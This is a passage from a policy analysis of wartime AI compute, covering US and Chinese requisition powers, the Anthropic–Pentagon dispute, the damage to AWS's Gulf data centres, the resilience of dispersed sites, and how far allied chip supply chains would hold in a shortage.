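According to Rozenshtein, the strength of the government's legal case depended largely on what it wanted. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone, but Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government here. A demand to retrain Claude would have been much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and forcing Anthropic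 to make one could violate its right to free speech.

The government did not use the Act when the deadline passed, so the dispute left the Act's power over AI companies untested. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and courts gave mixed preliminary rulings in March and April.

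Rozenshtein also pointed out a contradiction in the Pentagon's position. To use the Act, the department would have had to argue that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defence while also calling the company a supply-chain risk.

The dispute was about a model and its terms of use, so it is only a partial guide to a fight over compute. The Pentagon could turn to other AI companies, several of which had reportedly accepted its terms. It would have fewer alternatives if it needed a million chips at once, since only a handful of companies have that many. But those companies would have less reason to object to renting out computing power than Anthropic had to object to dropping its limits on weapons and surveillance.

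### The voluntary precedent of 2020

The United States has already pooled computing power in an emergency without forcing anyone to contribute. In March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week. It grew to 43 members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, universities and national laboratories. Members donated computing time, and a panel of experts matched it to research proposals, usually within days. The consortium supported more than 100 projects, including some that screened drugs and simulated how infected droplets spread indoors.

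The consortium's total capacity grew from 330 petaflops to about 600. Supercomputers are normally rated on 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about 67 trillion operations a second, so the consortium was equivalent to roughly 9,000 H100s for that kind of work (600 ÷ 0.067). Companies could donate that much without disappointing many customers, but donating a million H100e would mean giving up about $1.6 billion a month. That figure is scaled up from a 100-megawatt data centre full of Blackwell chips, which has about 125,000 H100e and earns nearly $200 million a month, by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate.

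In October 2021 a White House committee published a plan for a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve. A small office would sign agreements with computer owners before a crisis, keep a list of experts and rehearse bringing them together. Owners would promise to share machines already in use, which would avoid the cost of storing idle chips. No such reserve seems to have been set up.

The plan resembles the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree to provide aircraft to the Pentagon in emergencies in exchange for government business in peacetime. The Pentagon has called up the fleet three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. A similar agreement could work for cloud companies, which already compete for large government contracts. It would also avoid most of the legal uncertainty, because the companies would have agreed to the terms beforehand.

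### China's power to requisition

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition private property, a power that the American Act lost in 1953. Once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilisation, the authorities can requisition facilities, equipment and sites from companies and individuals, who must comply but are entitled to compensation. The law also allows the state to take control of whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. If the country faces a direct threat, the government and the military leadership can act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

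Data centres clearly count as facilities and equipment, so Chinese officials would not need to argue the point as American lawyers do over cloud services. Beijing could often get what it wanted without invoking the law, since it owns the big telecommunications companies and has strong influence over private ones. It is also linking data centres into a national computing network, which should make it easier to move work between them.

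But China has about 3 million H100e on its territory, compared with about 22 million in the United States. If the US government took 10% of the compute on its territory, the Chinese government would have to take 73% to get the same amount. It might also have to find the smuggled chips first, and it could not requisition chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Europe's powers cover factories

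The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 contains emergency powers over chip production. If a severe shortage threatens critical sectors, EU governments can declare a crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then require certain factories to fill crisis orders first, mainly those that accepted this duty in return for public money or special status. It can also buy chips on behalf of several countries.

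These powers would bring Europe very little AI compute, since its factories make almost no AI chips and the Act does not cover cloud services. All 27 member states called for a revised Chips Act in September 2025, but a revision that dealt only with factories would still leave out cloud services.

National governments have broader powers. Under a 2023 French law, for example, the cabinet can requisition goods and services when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the nation. This could cover a data centre, but American companies run much of Europe's cloud computing. The government could take control of the building and still need engineers and software from the United States to keep the service running. An agreement with Washington would probably be more useful to France than the power to requisition.

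### From a legal order to a working system

An operator can clear the running jobs from a large cluster within hours. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they would lose little progress if a run were paused. The government's own preparations would usually take much longer than clearing the cluster.

Classified work is the hardest to move, because it needs secure buildings, separate networks and staff with security clearances. Getting a top-level clearance often takes more than six months. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run classified services under the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so a priority order under that contract would be the quickest way to start. But these services are probably a small part of the companies' total capacity, and converting ordinary data centres to the same standard would take time.

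The government could get around part of this limit by training a model on unclassified data in a commercial data centre, then copying the finished model to a secure site for use with secret information. It would still have to protect the model from theft during training.

Moving data can also be slow. Sending 10 petabytes of drone video over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about nine days (80 million gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 800,000 seconds). Shipping the disks by truck might be faster.

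Software limits which chips would be useful to a government. Without changes, programs written for Nvidia's chips run poorly or not at all on Google's or Amazon's. A government that wanted to use a cluster of Google's chips would do best to ask for Google's engineers as well, or to run a model that Google had already adapted to them.

The Pentagon also depends on the companies that supply its models. According to *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in March that the Anthropic dispute had made him worry about software failing or refusing a task during a war. Control of the chips would not solve that problem unless the government also had a model it could run by itself.

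### Which civilian users would lose out?

The government could limit the harm by taking chips from research first. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on running models for its users. If other developers had a similar split, the government could take a large amount of compute before ordinary users noticed. AI progress would slow later, which would be a serious drawback if the government wanted to stay ahead of a rival's models.

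A shortage of compute for services would do more immediate damage, and a cloud company may not know which of its customers' programs are essential. Using the Act's survey powers, as Baker suggests, would help officials identify those programs, but only if they gathered the information before the crisis. When Baker wrote in 2021, the Commerce Department had last published an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994.

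The US government can depend least on the chips that American companies keep abroad, because the host government could block an order from Washington. Allies might agree to share the chips, but they could also want them for themselves.

### How much compute would the armed forces need?

There seems to be no public estimate of how much AI compute a major war would require. In May 2026 David Deptula, a retired American general, warned that a shortage of computing capacity "could be catastrophic", but Ma reports no figure from him. AI software helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the first days of the war with Iran. They apparently used computing they already had, which suggests that finding targets does not take a large share of a country's chips.

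A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a million military staff each use AI models to generate a million tokens (about 750,000 words) a day. If one H100e produces 1,000 tokens a second, this takes about 12,000 H100e running all the time (a trillion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000). Handling peaks of five times the average would take about 60,000, less than 0.3% of the American stock. All the inputs are invented, and analysing video or running AI agents around the clock could need far more, but even ten times as much would be under 3% of the stock.

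Training needs more compute. Taking over a site the size of Colossus 2, which has nearly 1.2 million H100e, would use about 5% of the American stock, and a race with a rival to build the best model could require far more.

The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 financial year includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If two thirds of that went on servers at $18,000 per H100e, it would buy about 1.7 million H100e, or nearly 8% of the American stock in mid-2026. That would cover the everyday uses in the calculation above many times over, so the Pentagon probably also plans to train models or expects its use to grow quickly.

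The Pentagon may not get the money. The request was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. CBS News reports that by June, Republican leaders of the appropriations committee doubted this was possible. Democrats are due to take control of the House in January 2027. If Congress refuses the request, the Pentagon will depend even more on compute that companies own.

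## How much computing capacity would survive attack and loss of power?

The United States and China would probably keep most of their AI compute if they lost several large data centres, because each has many sites far apart. A small country could lose nearly all of its compute. Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain stopped working in April 2026 during the war with Iran and was still closed in mid-November. Power failures can stop many more chips at once than damage to buildings can, but usually for a shorter time.

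### What happened in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres. It had three zones in the United Arab Emirates and three in Bahrain when the war began on 28 February, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

On 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. AWS (2026) reported that firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain lost power at almost the same time. AWS said drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and a strike close to a Bahrain facility had damaged equipment there. Water from the firefighting added to the damage.

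| Date of notice | State of the regions | AWS's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone down | Several hours |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone down | At least a day |
| 30 April | UAE unreliable, Bahrain unavailable | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone cannot be restored | No date |

Usable capacity fell by more than the capacity of the damaged zones. AWS's main storage service kept working after the first UAE zone failed, because engineers had designed it to survive the loss of one zone. When the second failed, customers could not start new work in the third, although its machines were still running. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that standard recovery plans did not work once two zones were lost. A government relying on the surviving zone for urgent work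 would have been unable to start new jobs there for at least a day.

Most customers moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a database company that runs on AWS, reports that customers who already kept copies in another region noticed little or nothing. Those with everything in Bahrain had about a month to leave, and by 8 April they could no longer move or restore their databases. The Dubai company Careem moved overnight, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica report. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that some banks had trouble in March.

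These moves saved the customers' services but not the Gulf's computing capacity. The work now runs on machines in other countries, whose governments have priority in using them in a crisis. The moves also required spare capacity elsewhere, which AWS had because the two regions were a tiny part of its business. Daily.dev puts the charges that AWS waived in the first two months at $150 million. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) gives AWS's second-quarter revenue as $42.2 billion, so the waived charges were about 0.5% of two months' revenue.

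AWS has not disclosed how many AI chips or megawatts it lost, or whether the chips burned or are intact in closed buildings. It did not confirm direct damage after a second disruption in Bahrain in late March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, and that Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises. By September AWS was also listing the third UAE zone as affected, without explaining why.

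### How Ukraine moved its data abroad

Ukraine had kept most state data on servers inside the country. Its parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, to let ministries use foreign clouds. In June, Microsoft reported that the government had moved many of its most important systems within ten weeks, and that a Russian missile had hit a government data centre early in the war.

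Amazon says PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data to AWS in less than 45 days. Copying the data would take only days over a fast connection, so adapting the software probably took longer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says Ukraine also moved intelligence and targeting data to the cloud and kept operating with little interruption.

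Foreign clouds protected Ukraine's data well, but they made its government dependent on foreign companies and on working network connections to them. Ukraine also needed fairly ordinary computing, whereas a state that wanted to train large AI models abroad would need an ally to give up scarce chips, a much bigger request than storing a few petabytes of data.

By mid-2024 Ukraine had lost more than two thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to occupation, destruction and damage, according to the International Energy Agency. Data centres and telephone companies used batteries and diesel generators to keep running through repeated power cuts that often lasted for hours.

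That would be much harder for a large AI site. Generators burn roughly 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 650,000 litres a day, or more than 20 tanker trucks. Without backup, a cluster with power for 16 hours a day would do at most two thirds of its normal work. It would return to full capacity once steady power was restored, unless the cuts had damaged its equipment.

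### Why concentration sets the loss

Suppose two states each have a million H100e of compute. The concentrated state has half of its compute in three large sites, and the dispersed state has half in thirty medium-sized sites. Both keep the other half in hundreds of small sites that stay safe. These numbers are invented.

| | Concentrated state | Dispersed state |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in each of the main sites | 167,000 H100e | 17,000 H100e |
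| Loss if two main sites fail | 333,000 H100e | 33,000 H100e |
| Average loss if each main site has a 10% chance of failing | 50,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e |
| Chance of losing more than 15% of all compute | 27% | 0.05% |

Spreading computing capacity across many sites greatly reduces the loss when an enemy can disable only a few of them. When every site faces the same risk, dispersal makes a very large loss much less likely but does not change the average loss.

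The calculation assumes that sites fail independently. If the thirty sites shared three power grids, ten to a grid, one grid failure would stop 167,000 H100e, as much as losing one large site in the concentrated state. So the number of sites is a poor measure of safety unless they have separate power and network connections.

### Concentration in the United States and China

Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, holds about 5% of the compute in the United States. The sixty or so largest sites in the world average roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents each, so losing ten sites of that size would reduce US compute by about 9%. The average may include sites still under construction, in which case the loss would be smaller.

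American data centres are more concentrated by region than by site. Northern Virginia has about 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity and 25% of the capacity in the Americas, according to a 2024 study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission. These figures cover all data centres, but many of the largest AI sites are in other states.

In July 2024, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres, together drawing 1,500 megawatts, to switch to backup power at once. They kept running, but the sudden drop in demand disturbed the grid. In October 2025, a fault at AWS in the same region disrupted banking, logistics and government work, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Neither event involved an attack or lasting damage.

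China seems less dependent on giant sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds under 3% of the country's 3 million H100e, and only three of the world's 60 largest sites are in China. But the government steers new data centres into eight hub regions, including the one that contains Horinger, and wanted these hubs to receive over 60% of the country's new computing power by 2025. There is no public count of how many sites in each hub depend on the same power lines, so China's regional risk could be as high as America's.

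### How long would recovery take?

The ranges below are rough and assume that engineers can work safely.

| What fails | Likely time to recover |
|---|---|
| Network or its software | Hours to days |
| Grid power, with the site undamaged | Hours to days |
| Cooling equipment | Weeks to months |
| Large transformers, with no spare | Two years or more |
| AI chips, with Taiwan producing | Months |
| AI chips, with Taiwan stopped | Possibly years |

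AWS fixed a network fault in Tokyo in under six hours in November 2026, and machines that were already running kept working. Its first recovery forecasts for the Gulf were far too optimistic, perhaps because it initially treated the failures there as local power problems. Damaged buildings need new wiring and cooling, and often permission from the authorities, before anyone can turn the chips back on. An owner with a suitable spare transformer at another site could avoid the long wait for a new one.

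Failures of power, cooling and networks leave the chips intact, so the owner could move them to another building with spare electricity. Replacements for destroyed chips have to come from new production. If Colossus 2 lost all its chips, replacing them would take less than two weeks of world output at 2026 rates, but if Taiwan had stopped producing, it would take eight months of all the remaining output outside China.

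### Are distant data centres hard to disable for long?

The Gulf sites were within a few hundred kilometres of Iran, while Colossus 2 is more than 10,000 kilometres from China. An enemy that far away would have few weapons able to reach a data centre and many other uses for them. It might also have to attack repeatedly, because owners could repair damaged equipment or move work elsewhere. Large campuses often have several buildings with separate cooling, so damage to one might not stop the others.

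Some historical evidence supports this view. German arms production hardly fell after the bombing of Schweinfurt in 1943, and Ukrainian engineers have repeatedly restored power after attacks. AWS did not rebuild quickly in Bahrain, but this is weak evidence against the view, because the war continued nearby and AWS could serve its customers from other regions.

The argument is convincing for buildings deep inside the United States or China. It is weaker for chips, which repair crews cannot make, and for grid or software failures, because distance gives little protection against them. It is also weaker for data centres in Taiwan, South Korea or the Gulf, which do not have that distance.

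### What protection would cost

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th sector that the US government designates as critical infrastructure. One agency would set security standards and coordinate the response to an attack. The paper also calls for $2 billion in physical and cyber defences by 2030, and at least $500 billion on top of planned investment in what it calls "AI compute generation", partly so that backup sites can take over.

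Duplicating the full American stock of 22 million H100e would cost about $400 billion in servers alone, at the $18,000 per H100e used earlier. Companies could provide most of the benefit for less by agreeing in advance which work to drop after a loss. Official status costs little by comparison but does not increase the number of chips.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends giving the most important clusters priority for electricity, fibre and transformers, spreading data centres across regions, and holding a reserve of grid parts. It does not estimate what these measures would cost. If large transformers cost $10 million each, a hundred would cost $1 billion, less than 1% of what the big cloud companies spend in a year. But manufacturers build many transformers to order, so a spare might not fit the site that needs it.

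The UAE is reconsidering its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the project expect a network of data centres across the country instead, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times). The developer, G42, says work is going to plan. Other options include blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains, according to *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* (NDTV Profit).

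Nobody has published the cost of these changes. The first gigawatt has a budget of $30 billion. If all five cost the same, the total would be $150 billion, and a 10% increase would add $15 billion. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* warns that dispersal would also slow the training of large models, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The slowdown depends on the links between sites, and Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. Dispersal would slow answers to users' requests much less, because a few chips can handle each request.

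On-site power would protect a data centre from a grid failure. New American gas plants have recently cost around $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, so supplying a 1-gigawatt site would cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion, or 7% to 8% of the Abu Dhabi budget for the same capacity. Such a plant would still depend on its pipeline. In Texas in February 2021, frozen wells and pipelines cut the gas supply to power stations when their power was most needed.

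## What does a coalition add to its members' capacity?

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands carry out nearly all the steps in producing the world's AI chips, roughly 35 million H100e a year. None could make more than a small part of that alone, and losing either Taiwan or South Korea would cut the group's output by more than four fifths. Their governments have laws to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China, but no known agreement obliges them to supply one another in a shortage.

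### Why capacity does not add up

Suppose country A can make processor dies for 100 chips and memory for 10, while country B can make dies for 10 and memory for 100. The scarcest input sets the output in each case:

| | Dies for | Memory for | Chips made |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| B alone | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A and B together | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The two members make 10 chips each on their own and 110 together. If either leaves, the other goes back to making 10, so each has a veto over 100 of the 110 chips.

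A third country that could make only dies for 50 chips would add nothing, because the two partners would have no spare memory for them. A country that could make only memory for 50 chips would not raise output either, but it would protect the coalition if B left. A and the newcomer could then make 60 chips, while A alone could make only 10.

### What the group would lose without one member

The same method gives the rough figures in the table for the countries that make advanced chips, assuming that the missing member stops supplying the others and the rest operate as before.

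| Missing member | What the others lose | Output in the first year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 35 million |
| Taiwan | Most processor dies and nearly all advanced packaging | about 2 million |
| South Korea | 83% to 85% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 5 to 6 million |
| Japan | Most advanced photoresist and some equipment | 9 million if stocks last three months |
| Netherlands | New EUV machines, and perhaps servicing | Close to normal at first |
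| United States | Chip designs, design software and equipment | Unclear |

The South Korean figure comes from market shares. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts SK Hynix and Samsung's combined share of the HBM market at roughly 85%, and the newer data cited above put it at 83%. That leaves 15% to 17% for other suppliers, mainly the American company Micron. The figure for Japan is only illustrative, because chipmakers do not publish their stocks of photoresist. Japanese companies also have some plants abroad, which other governments would try to keep open.

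Losing the Netherlands would mainly stop the coalition from expanding its chip production. If ASML also withdrew its engineers, output would fall as machines went out of adjustment, perhaps over a year or more. But ASML gets the light sources for its EUV machines from its own plant in California and the mirrors from Germany, so the Dutch government could not hold out for long either.

South Korea comes closest to having a complete chip supply chain, since Samsung makes processors and memory and also packages chips. The country still needs foreign machines and materials, and it would need time to adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's fabs.

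A neutral member might also keep selling chips to everyone. The coalition could then still buy them but could no longer deny them to China.

### What binds the members

The firmest commitments are national export laws. Since 2023 Japan has required licences for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands has required them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Each government can change its rules without asking the others, and the rules contain no provisions on supplying allies.

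Much of this cooperation depends on American pressure. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, says that South Korean firms restricted memory sales and plant upgrades in China after direct pressure from Washington. American law also applies to foreign goods made with American technology. But the Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act showed that American pressure has limits.

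Taiwan's law is weak given its importance, because exporting AI chips to China without authorisation is not yet a crime there. In October 2026 Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin told Bloomberg that the government would add AI chips and servers to its list of controlled goods, but he gave no date. Listing them would make unauthorised exports a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (Business Times, 2026) had reported in June that leaders in Taipei were uneasy about restricting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market.

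The broadest arrangement is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the Netherlands signed at the start, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member by June. That list does not include Taiwan, which the Elcano Royal Institute had earlier described as a guest.

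The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no obligations. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships and "intend" to cooperate more closely on security. On AI technology, they promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration sets no rule for dividing chips in a shortage and no penalty for a member that keeps them all.

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration (reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and sets up working groups, including one on supply chains. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" over AI (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign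 AI Supply Chain Pact*).

| Arrangement | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Require export licences | Law |
| American controls on foreign-made goods | Restrict allied firms' sales to China | Law |
| Taiwan's AI chip controls | Would make unauthorised exports to China a crime | Plan without a date |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Encourages cooperation | Statement of intent |
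| San Francisco Declaration | Defines shared interests and sets up working groups | Statement of intent |

ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticises the lack of concrete projects and mechanisms, and says that partners understandably doubt whether the United States will remain committed. The working groups could eventually produce firmer agreements. Until they do, Pax Silica is better evidence of which governments want to side with the United States than of what they would do in a war.

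### Would allied data centres add compute?

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together. Its members would speed up approval of one another's investments, pool capital and invest jointly in scarce materials. They would not need a formal organisation or a common position on every question of AI policy.

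Electricity is the best argument for the plan. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023 and China about 9,500. Adding America's main allies and India would nearly triple the American total and put the group well ahead of China. The Gulf states generated only about 800, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the region could host as many data centres as the world will need.

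Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, points out that building more data centres in Europe would probably change where chips go without adding to the world's total, because chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum.

Both arguments can be right, depending on whether American sites have enough power. The United States receives about 27 million H100e a year (78% of 35 million). If a tenth of those chips could not be powered for a year, allied sites with spare power could run those 2.7 million H100e in the meantime. That is about half of all the compute outside the United States and China. If American sites had enough power for every chip, moving some abroad would not increase the coalition's total compute, though it would spread the risk of attack.

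Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured by power capacity. It counts existing and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts and assumes that companies will build most of them.

| | Europe's capacity | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | about 2 GW | about 5% |
| 2031, default forecast | almost 21 GW | slightly above 5% |
| 2031, ambitious policy | about 55 GW | 15% |

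The 55 gigawatts are 15% of the forecast world total of about 370 gigawatts. The default forecast may be too high because announced sites often fall behind schedule, though plans that are not yet public could offset this. The ambitious target looks unachievable without much faster construction. The EU's main programme would support up to five data centres with around 100,000 chips each, which would need about 1 gigawatt in total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun more than a year after the programme's announcement.

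Europe 2031 also argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such a bloc to the oil exporters in OPEC. They think countries hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

That seems too optimistic for normal times. Five per cent of the world's stock was about 1.5 million H100e in mid-2026, and chipmakers produce that much in 16 days. If Taiwan stopped producing, the same share would equal ten months of the remaining output outside China, and threatening to withhold it would be much more effective. American ownership of many European data centres would also make the threat harder to carry out. Europe has stronger leverage through ASML than through its data centres.

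### Does the coalition need to match China's scale?

Rhodium Group argues that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. China has both a huge protected home market and the factories to supply it. The proposed coalition includes the G7, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Its members would open their markets to one another so that companies could sell enough outside China to justify new mines and factories.

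Rhodium Group compares the two sides by converting market shares into scores from 0 to 4 for eight layers of technology. The bloc dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and applications, while China dominates critical materials and connected devices and leads in energy. TSMC's active capacity below 7 nanometres alone is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC.

These scores are a poor guide to wartime output because Rhodium Group averages them within each layer. A bloc with nine strong inputs but no tenth would score well and make no chips. For AI chips, the United States needs its allies more for the production steps it lacks than for their market size.

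Scale matters more for materials and over a longer period. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that Rhodium Group considers, and a new rare earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years on average. By 2030, China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American projection. Huawei's systems use 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so 280 gigawatts of them would match only about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. China would still have enough electricity to match American compute, but it would lack the chips to do so.

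China could also pressure whichever member depends most on its materials. Rhodium Group therefore proposes a punitive tariff that all members would impose automatically if China used its exports to coerce a member. The tariff would make it harder for China to single out one country. But it would also hurt members that China had left alone, and they would be tempted to drop out.

### Would members share in a shortage?

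The COVID-19 vaccine shortage of 2021 is a discouraging precedent for sharing goods in short supply. In January the EU began requiring permission to export vaccines, and in March Italy used the rule to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The US government used the Defense Production Act to give American vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies. India, which many poorer countries relied on, halted most of its exports from the spring until late in the year.

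The EU nevertheless allowed most vaccine exports. By late March it had approved 380 export requests and refused one. It also had a reason not to cut off Britain, because Pfizer's European production relied on lipids (fatty molecules) from the British company Croda.

The United States gave allies a more recent reason for doubt in June 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

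The case is strong evidence that an American security decision can cut off allies within days. It does little to show that Washington would hoard chips, because the Commerce Department was apparently worried about cyberattacks, not a shortage, and Americans lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep models they can run on their own machines.

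The usual reply to such worries is that mutual dependence deters members from breaking their commitments. Suppose A and B each normally get half of the 110 chips. If A kept the whole first year's output, B would stop sending memory and A would make only 10 chips a year from then on.

| Length of the crisis | A shares | A keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 55 | 110 |
| Two years | 110 | 120 |
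| Three years | 165 | 130 |

Dependence therefore deters A only if A expects the crisis to last more than about two years. If A expected a short war, it might take the chips and repair the relationship later. In practice, B could often retaliate sooner by withholding something other than memory.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, despite the two countries' mutual dependence. South Korean fabs kept running because Japan still granted licences and some suppliers shipped from other countries. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Governments can evidently restrict trade in chip materials without severely damaging each other's industries, at least in peacetime.

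Members with no scarce input to withhold would be in the weakest position. South Korea could respond to an American refusal to share by withholding memory chips, but Australia and India have no comparable option. The Elcano Royal Institute expects the United States to prioritise allies over countries that are only customers during a disruption, though no Pax Silica text requires this.

If Taiwan stopped producing chips, most allies would get very few new ones, even if the United States took no more than its usual share. Factories outside Taiwan and China might make 1.8 million H100e a year. If these were divided in the same proportions as recent deliveries, about 320,000 would go to countries other than the United States. Those countries have 5 to 6 million H100e and would lose about 410,000 a year at an annual failure rate of 7.5%, so their stock would slowly shrink.

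### What could China gain from partners?

China's most likely partners could help it keep compute running but could do little to increase its chip production. Russia has at most about 50,000 H100e and no advanced fabs. It could send China gas and electricity, but China already has more power than its chips can use. Russian helium would be more useful, since China relied heavily on Qatari supplies before the Hormuz crisis and Russia has a large helium plant near the Chinese border.

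The Gulf states could offer money and data centres full of American chips. The first gigawatt of the planned Abu Dhabi project would hold about 1.25 million H100e, or roughly 40% of China's current stock, if it had as much compute per gigawatt as Carnegie's model data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that Gulf governments have uncomfortably close ties to Beijing. But the United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, and a Gulf state that let China use these chips would risk losing American software, spare parts and new deliveries.

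South-East Asia probably matters more in the short term, because it hosts many of the 750,000 to 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. If host governments refused to enforce American rules during a war, China could keep using these chips for as long as the network connections and machines kept working. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, but Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not on The National's list of members in June.

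Even friendly governments have been reluctant to commit to Chinese hardware. Rhodium Group says that Huawei's attempts to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia failed under the threat of American retaliation. China also has few chips to spare for partners.

China would gain far more if South Korea became neutral and sold it HBM. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processor dies in 2027 for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips, depending on yields and how much capacity goes to AI. With enough memory, and counting each chip as half an H100, that would be 600,000 to 3 million H100e a year, compared with about 500,000 under a full embargo at 2026 production rates. South Korea would have strong reasons to refuse, because its memory plants depend on American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and American troops help defend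 it.
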